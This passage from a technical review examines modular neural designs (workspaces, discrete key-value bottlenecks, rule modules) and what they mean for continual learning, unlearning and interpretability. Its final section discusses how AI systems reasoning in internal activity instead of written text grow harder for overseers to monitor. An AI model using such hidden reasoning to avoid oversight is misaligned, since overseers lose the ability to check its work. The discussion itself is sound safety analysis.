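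Other researchers have since looked for workspaces in models that were not designed to have one. Gurnee and colleagues found properties associated with a global workspace in large language models. Huang and Wang (2026) built on that study in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, which examines models that process both images and text. They found that the question a model is asked affects which concepts are easiest to read from its internal states, and that altering those concepts can change its answer. If large models develop a workspace during ordinary training, there is less reason to design one into them.

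Some researchers still build in a narrow channel. *Causal Latent Workspaces for Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a Transformer that passes its input through the same block four times and reads from a set of workspace slots before each pass. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (2026) applies global workspace theory on a larger scale, to broadcasts among language-model agents.

### From shared codes to keys and values

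A channel can also be narrow because it carries only a fixed set of messages. In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021), Liu, Lamb and colleagues, including Goyal, Mozer and Bengio, split each message between modules into segments and replace each segment with the nearest vector in a codebook shared by all the modules. With eight segments per message, a Transformer's accuracy on questions about pairs of shapes rose from 76 to 88 percent. Liu and colleagues also report significant improvements in predicting six of eight Atari games, although only five of their p-values are below the usual 0.05 threshold. They caution that the method helps only if communication between modules matters for the task.

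The discrete key-value bottleneck uses codebooks for a different purpose, which is to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on new data. Each entry in these codebooks pairs a key with a value, as in attention. In the main experiments of Träuble and colleagues, an image goes through the following steps:

1. A pretrained encoder, whose parameters stay fixed, turns the image into a vector.
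2. The network multiplies this vector by 256 fixed random matrices to get 256 shorter vectors of 14 numbers each.
3. Each short vector has its own codebook of 4,096 keys. The network finds the nearest key and fetches the value stored with it, which has one number for each of the ten classes.
4. The network averages the 256 values and uses a softmax to turn the average into class probabilities.

Träuble and colleagues place the keys before the main training begins. They run unlabelled images through the encoder, move the keys to where the resulting vectors fall, and then freeze them. After that, only the values learn. An image of a truck changes the 256 values it fetches and leaves the other million or so alone. In an ordinary output layer, each image adjusts weights that all later predictions depend on, so a long run of trucks can overwrite what the layer learned about birds. (Later work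 used this separation to remove knowledge on purpose.)

The protection is only partial, because different images can share a key. One of the trained models fetched most of its keys between 10,000 and 150,000 times each. It processed each training image 2,000 times, so each of these keys was used for roughly 5 to 75 images.

### When a changed input gets the same answer

Rounding to the nearest key can also prevent small changes in the input from affecting the network's prediction. Suppose a codebook has only two keys, (0, 0) and (1, 1). An input at (0.2, 0.3) is closer to the first key, with squared distances of 0.13 and 1.13. If a change in lighting moves the input to (0.4, 0.3), the squared distances become 0.25 and 0.85, so the network fetches the same value and makes the same prediction. A larger change, to (0.7, 0.6), gives squared distances of 0.85 and 0.25, so the network fetches the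 other value.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Träuble and colleagues turns this into a bound on the error. The loss *L* measures how wrong the predictions are, and *c* is a constant. For a network with the bottleneck and *n* training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$L_{\text{changed}} \le L_{\text{train}} + c\sqrt{2\ln(2e/\delta)/n} + \mathcal{B}.$$

The left side is the expected loss on changed inputs. The right side contains the average loss on the training examples, a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows, and a term $\mathcal{B}$ for the damage done by the change. $\mathcal{B}$ is zero if every changed input keeps the same nearest key as the original. The move to (0.4, 0.3) meets this condition, but the move to (0.7, 0.6) does not. For a network without the bottleneck, $\mathcal{B}$ is generally above zero, and the bound also has a term that depends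 on how flexible the network is.

With 256 codebooks, the prediction is certain to stay the same only if all 256 choices do. Träuble and colleagues point out that the random matrices help meet this demanding condition because they reduce the number of dimensions in the vectors, which removes changes in many directions. In their tests, adding random noise to the images had little effect on accuracy until the images were nearly unrecognizable.

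The evidence that the bottleneck prevents forgetting comes mainly from the experiments, not the theorem. The theorem compares upper limits on the error, and a network with a higher limit doesn't necessarily make more errors. It also covers inputs that change while their labels stay the same, whereas forgetting depends on the order of the training examples.

### Learning two classes at a time

Träuble and colleagues ran their main test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They split the classes into five sets of two and trained on each set for 2,000 epochs (passes through the data) before moving on to the next. The network could not use replay, a common remedy for forgetting that revisits old images, and it received no signal when a new set began. They then tested whether it could tell all ten classes apart. Ordinary output layers on the same encoders forgot most of the earlier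 classes.

The bottleneck reached 77.3 percent accuracy with the ConvMixer encoder. The closest rival, SDMLP, a network based on a theory of human long-term memory, had reached 71 percent with the same encoder. SDMLP's developers had reported better results for two other methods, but one of them requires a signal when a new set begins. The other had been trained for one epoch per set, and its accuracy collapsed when Träuble and colleagues trained it for 2,000.

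With four other encoders, the bottleneck's accuracy ranged from 62.5 percent to 91.3 percent. The highest accuracy came with CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. That gap of almost 29 points is more than four times the bottleneck's lead over SDMLP. As with the rules in NPS, performance depends heavily on the quality of an earlier stage that the new design does not provide.

The order of training hardly mattered, which is the clearest evidence that the bottleneck itself limits forgetting. For every encoder, the final accuracy was about the same as when the network saw all ten classes together, and the values it learned differed by only 2 or 3 percent. When Träuble and colleagues cut each codebook to 256 pairs or fewer, so that more classes had to share keys, the two ways of training gave different results, as one would expect if separate storage protects old knowledge. Training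 order also made little difference on ImageNet, where the network reached 49.0 percent accuracy when it learned 1,000 classes two at a time and 49.9 percent when it saw them all together.

Träuble and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an encoder that already picks out features relevant to the new task, since the bottleneck can't improve the encoder. They also expect compression to reduce accuracy somewhat, and say an ordinary linear output layer may do better when all the classes are available at once.

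Compression can greatly reduce accuracy. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026) tried to recognize 300 people by replacing each face with one code from a single codebook. It identified at most 7 percent correctly, compared with 73 percent when it searched the encoder's original vectors, and larger codebooks did not help. The key-value bottleneck is much less coarse because it combines 256 codes per image, and its CIFAR-10 test has far fewer classes to separate.

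### The bottleneck on text

Diera, Galke and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Continual Learning for Small Language Models with a Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, tested the design on text with BERT, a small language model, as the frozen encoder. In the hardest test, the network learned eight categories of news one at a time, without being told which task an article belonged to. The bottleneck scored about 81 percent, compared with 17 percent for a method that stores and replays old examples and 3 percent for frozen BERT with an ordinary output layer. With 52 categories, its lead over the replay method was smaller, at 48 percent to 36 percent.

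This success depended on setting the keys in advance. Diera and colleagues got good results when they set the keys using either Wikipedia text or all the articles without their labels. When they instead set the keys from each new batch of articles as it arrived, accuracy on the eight categories fell to 30 percent. Träuble and colleagues also set their keys in advance, so neither study shows that the full system can learn continually from the incoming data alone.

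The advantage disappeared when the network knew which task each text came from and had a separate output layer for each task. On pairs of newsgroup topics, the bottleneck scored 97.1 percent, compared with 96.8 for an established method against forgetting and 96.4 for frozen BERT with no protection. Freezing the encoder was nearly enough by itself in this setting. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for continual learning, also describes a fully frozen encoder as the most direct and robust way to keep old knowledge stable.

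The bottleneck did worse than the other methods when the labels stayed the same and only the subject matter changed. The task was to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, with a new type of product at each stage. The best version of the bottleneck scored 83.9 percent, while the other methods scored between 84.3 and 88.7. Diera and colleagues suggest that storing knowledge separately, which protects it from being overwritten, also makes it harder to carry over from one type of product to another. Theorem 3.1 covers this kind of shift, but it rules out a loss only when the new inputs fetch the same keys, and reviews of cameras and books may often fetch different ones.

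## Do these designs make networks easier to understand, predict and correct?

Engineers value modular machines partly because they can replace or remove one part without rebuilding the rest. In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) hopes for similar benefits in neural networks and thinks mainstream AI research undervalues modularity.

For neural networks, this hope combines three claims: that people can see which module does what, that the network behaves consistently in new cases, and that people can change one piece of its knowledge without disturbing the rest. One can be true without the others. For example, a network could apply the same rule to every ball even if no one could tell which part contains the rule.

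All three properties would help people oversee an AI system. But the main texts of the four papers present the designs as ways to generalize better, save computation or forget less, and contain no argument about AI safety. The link to safer systems is therefore an inference, only as strong as the evidence that the designs have each property.

### Do modules specialize?

People can see which module does what only if each module does something distinct. This is hard to check on real data, because nobody knows the correct way to divide up the task. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) avoided this problem by inventing tasks with known rules. Bengio worked on both the modular designs and this test, so the criticism doesn't come from rival researchers.

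In the simplest tasks, each example consists of two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label *c* that identifies one of *R* rules. The correct output is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2,$$

and each rule has its own pair of coefficients. If rule 1 has the coefficients 1 and 2, and rule 2 has 3 and −1, then for the inputs 1 and 2 the correct output is 5 under rule 1 and 1 under rule 2. Other tasks had rules suited to attention or to recurrent networks, where the rule could change at every step of a sequence. Ideally, a modular network would devote one module to each rule, so Mittal and colleagues always provided as many modules as there were rules. They compared four kinds of network:

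- **Monolithic:** one large network receives the numbers and the label together.
- **Modular:** every module receives the same inputs and produces an output and a confidence score. The network averages the outputs, giving more weight to modules with higher scores.
- **Modular with routing by context only:** the weights depend only on the label, so the two numbers can't distract the network. It still has to learn which module should handle which rule.
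- **Perfectly specialized:** the researchers set the weights themselves, so that each module handles exactly one rule.

They then measured two ways in which modules can fail to divide up the work. The first is collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing while others cover several rules. If all the rules are equally common and *p*(*m*) is module *m*'s average share of the work, one measure of collapse is

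$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m).$$

This is 0 when all the modules do equal work and 1 when at least one does none. The other failure is poor specialization, in which several modules contribute to the same rule. One measure of this is

$$S = 1 - \frac{I(m;r)}{\log R},$$

where *I*(*m*; *r*) is the mutual information between modules and rules, or how much the choice of module reveals about the rule. *S* is 0 if each module has its own rule and 1 if the choice of module reveals nothing.

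Suppose there are four rules. Modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, and module 4 handles the other two. Module 3 does nothing, so $C_W$ is 1, the worst possible score. Knowing which module is active still provides 1.5 of the 2 bits needed to identify the rule, so *S* is only 0.25. If all four modules instead contributed equally to every rule, $C_W$ would be a perfect 0, but *S* would be 1 because no module would have a distinct job.

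Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. The perfectly specialized networks usually performed best, especially when there were many rules, and they also learned faster. With only a few rules, monolithic networks often did about as well and sometimes better. The ordinary modular networks generally beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. They specialized poorly, and both collapse and specialization got worse as the number of rules grew. Routing based only on context helped somewhat, but these networks fell well short of perfect specialization.

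The ordinary modular networks were capable of the perfect solution, but training didn't find it. Mittal and colleagues conclude that such networks need further inductive biases, such as a penalty for using the modules unevenly. (COMET's developers, who trained all its rules equally at first, were dealing with the same problem.)

These results apply only indirectly to SCOFF and NPS, which select a single schema or rule, whereas the networks in this test blend the outputs of several modules. But selecting a single rule doesn't prevent one rule from performing two functions, or two rules from sharing one function. NPS separated four image transformations perfectly when it received their names, but spread its additions over several rules when it had one more rule than it needed. Anyone who wants to interpret such a network therefore has to check what each module does.

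### Modules in ordinary networks

Ordinary networks may also have modules that a search of individual neurons can miss, as Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. For example, a network might need the number *a* for one task and *b* for another, with one neuron holding *a* + *b* and a second holding *a* − *b*. Switching off either neuron damages both tasks, so the network seems to have no modules. But half the sum of the two neurons' values is always *a*, and half their difference is always *b*. Working with these combinations makes it possible to remove *a* and leave *b* intact.

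Saha and colleagues looked for such combinations in recurrent networks that had learned 11 tasks from cognitive science. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers scored how well they could disrupt either of these tasks while sparing the other. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when they switched off individual neurons and 0.47 when they switched off combinations.

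They also found combinations that separate content from style in vision models, and grammar from meaning in language models. For these models, they checked which images or sentences the combinations grouped together. They did not test whether removing one ability would spare the other, so the evidence is weaker than for the recurrent networks.

These findings weaken the case for building in modules purely to make a network easier to understand, but they don't eliminate it, because Saha and colleagues' method requires someone to name two functions in advance and supply examples of each. With SCOFF or NPS, people know the boundaries between parts from the start, but have to find out what each part does.

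### When a consistent rule is wrong

If all objects share the same rules, a network's behaviour is more uniform and so easier to predict, but it may still be wrong. A network trained only on balls of equal weight might learn to swap the velocities of colliding balls, because that is what happens when one such ball hits another at rest, head-on and with no energy lost. If a ball moving at a speed of 4 hits a resting ball three times as heavy, this rule predicts that the light ball will stop and the heavy one will move off at 4. The light ball actually bounces back at 2 and the heavy one moves forward at 2. Because the network applies the same rule to every ball, it will make the same mistake with every heavy one.

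A consistent mistake is easier to find and correct, because one test with a heavy ball would expose it, and fixing the shared rule would fix it for all the balls. With a monolithic network, testers might have to look for errors ball by ball. But until someone runs the heavy-ball test, the error affects every object that uses the shared rule.

A network can also apply a correct rule in the wrong place. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, only the label determined which rule was correct, but the ordinary modular networks could also use the two numbers when weighting their modules. These networks generally did worse than those that used the label alone, both on familiar inputs and on inputs unlike those in training. If a network's choice of rule depends partly on irrelevant features, a change in those features can make it choose wrongly, even if every rule is correct. SCOFF and NPS usually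 have no label and must infer the right rule from an object's state.

Modularity doesn't change a network's training objective, either. If the training examples favour unwanted behaviour, a shared rule will produce that behaviour consistently. Mittal and colleagues warn that collapse or badly distributed specialization could promote unwanted biases in systems the public uses. For instance, a module that handles both a common kind of case and a rare one may treat the rare cases like the common ones.

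### Deleting a class

The best evidence that people can change one piece of a network's knowledge on its own comes from the discrete key-value bottleneck, which stores what it learns in about a million separate values. In *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023), Shah, Träuble and colleagues, including Mozer, Bengio and Goyal, used it to make trained networks forget a class of images. Their introduction gives AI safety as a reason for removing the influence of harmful training data.

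The researchers ran images of the unwanted class through the network, recorded which key-value pairs it fetched, and blocked the pairs it fetched most often. An image that would have fetched a blocked pair now fetches the next-nearest one, which contains little information about the class. The method requires no further training. In a variant, the researchers blocked every pair that a random sample of the images fetched.

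On CIFAR-10 with the CLIP encoder, the network at first recognized 96.5 percent of test images in the unwanted class and 92.6 percent in the other nine classes. Blocking 180,000 pairs, about 17 percent of the total, reduced accuracy on the unwanted class to zero, while accuracy on the others was 92.9 percent.

Shah and colleagues compared this with SCRUB, a method that trains a network's outputs to diverge from those of its original version on the unwanted class and match them on everything else. They applied SCRUB to an ordinary output layer on the same encoder. Both methods reduced accuracy on the unwanted class to zero in all four tests. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the classes each network was supposed to keep. The LACUNA-100 dataset contains photographs of 100 celebrities.

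| Dataset | Blocking key-value pairs | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.36% | +1.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.20% | −0.91% |
| LACUNA-100 | −0.17% | −1.10% |
| ImageNet | +0.15% | +7.31% |

The bottleneck's changes also stayed below half a percent with a second encoder and with the variant of the method. Shah and colleagues treat the smallest change as the best result, but two of SCRUB's changes are improvements, probably because it continues to train on the classes it keeps. The bottleneck has a clearer advantage in computation. On CIFAR-10, blocking pairs took about 22 trillion operations and SCRUB took about 655 trillion.

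But the method is too coarse for many real requests. If someone asks for the removal of a single photograph, blocking its pairs only redirects it to neighbouring pairs that hold information about the same class, so the network would still recognize it. On CIFAR-100, removing more than six or eight classes at once, depending on the variant, significantly reduced accuracy on the remaining classes. The frozen encoder may also retain information about a deleted class. And deleting knowledge doesn't correct it, because a network that has forgotten trucks still has to give each truck one of its other labels.

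Language models are a harder case because their knowledge is less neatly separated. In *CodeUnlearn*, Wu, Dossou and Liu (2024) added a codebook to a Transformer and compared texts about a topic with copies in which they had replaced the topic's words. They then deleted the codes that appeared significantly more often in the original texts.

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, instead look for separate pieces of knowledge in language models that have no codebook. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a few features at a time. In their tests, a model had to forget facts about certain fictional authors while remembering others. Standard features were not selective enough for this, since even the five most selective features for an author were on average only about 1.9 times as active on text about that author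 as on other text.

Zehavi and colleagues attribute this partly to how an autoencoder learns. It reduces its error most by rebuilding the largest patterns in the activity, and facts about one author produce only small patterns. Their method, SCALPEL, also trains the features to respond similarly to different versions of the same facts and differently to other text, which raised the ratio from 1.9 to 24.5. In models with roughly one to two billion parameters, SCALPEL performed about as well as methods that change the model's weights. But it only filters out the chosen features while the model runs, so the knowledge remains in the weights. The key-value bottleneck may similarly leave knowledge of a class in its encoder.

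### Mozer's more recent position

Mozer has since turned to another source of inconsistent behaviour, Transformers' difficulty in tracking a changing situation. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out that a recurrent network does this directly, because it computes each new state from the previous one and the latest input. In a Transformer, information can pass from earlier words to later ones, but it moves only upwards through the layers, so each new state has to sit in a higher layer than the one before. If every update took one layer, a model with 40 layers could make only 40 updates.

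In one of their examples, Fred takes the day off work, gets out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked in 2025 what Fred should wear on his feet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for a river bank. When then asked whether he would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely.

Mozer and colleagues explain such errors by citing an earlier study that Mozer co-authored with Michael Lepori and Asma Ghandeharioun on another Google model. In that model's lower layers, the word "bank" remained ambiguous, and the river meaning became dominant only deep in the network. If this happens at layer six, layers one to five cannot use the result when the model processes the question about the cash machine. They may already have associated "bank" with money before the higher layers can correct them. Mozer and colleagues say that newer models make this error much less often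 but still consider it a sign of a fundamental limitation.

They concede that some tasks need far fewer layers than there are updates. For example, a Transformer can compute whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones by combining the digits in pairs in the first layer, combining the pairs into fours in the second, and so on. A string of 1,024 digits needs ten layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of layers proportional to log *n* is also enough to recognize certain simple formal languages in strings of length *n*. But their proof shows only that such solutions exist, not that a network can learn them. Training also failed to find the perfect solution that existed for the modular networks in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*

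Transformers can also get around the limit by reasoning in writing. If a model writes down that Fred is at a river bank, even its lowest layer can use that sentence afterwards. Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. They write that it is fine to talk oneself through a calculus problem, but odd to need constant reminders of how two characters in a novel are related. They want thinking to move from written text to the network's internal activity, which requires recurrence.

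To track a state indefinitely, a network has to pass it from one step to the next. Running the same layers several times is not enough, because the state still moves up through the layers with each new input. But passing the state between steps means that training can't process all the steps in parallel. Mozer and colleagues suggest limiting the slowdown by training an ordinary Transformer first and adding recurrence later.

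They do not cite any of the four modular papers. They come closest to those designs when they point out that a Transformer's state need not be monolithic. A model that has to follow two entities can store and update their locations separately, much as SCOFF does with object files. They also hope that future research will take structured, compositional states into account. But they don't propose building in object files, schemata or production rules, and recurrence is the only main component of SCOFF that they argue for.

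Less written reasoning would leave overseers with less to read, though this is an inference and not Mozer's stated view. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds that some changes to a model's architecture improve its ability to reason without writing anything down. Building such a model from modules would not necessarily make up for the loss of written reasoning. With a network like SCOFF, an overseer could record which schema each object file selects at every step, but would still have to work out what the schema does and what the numbers in the file mean.
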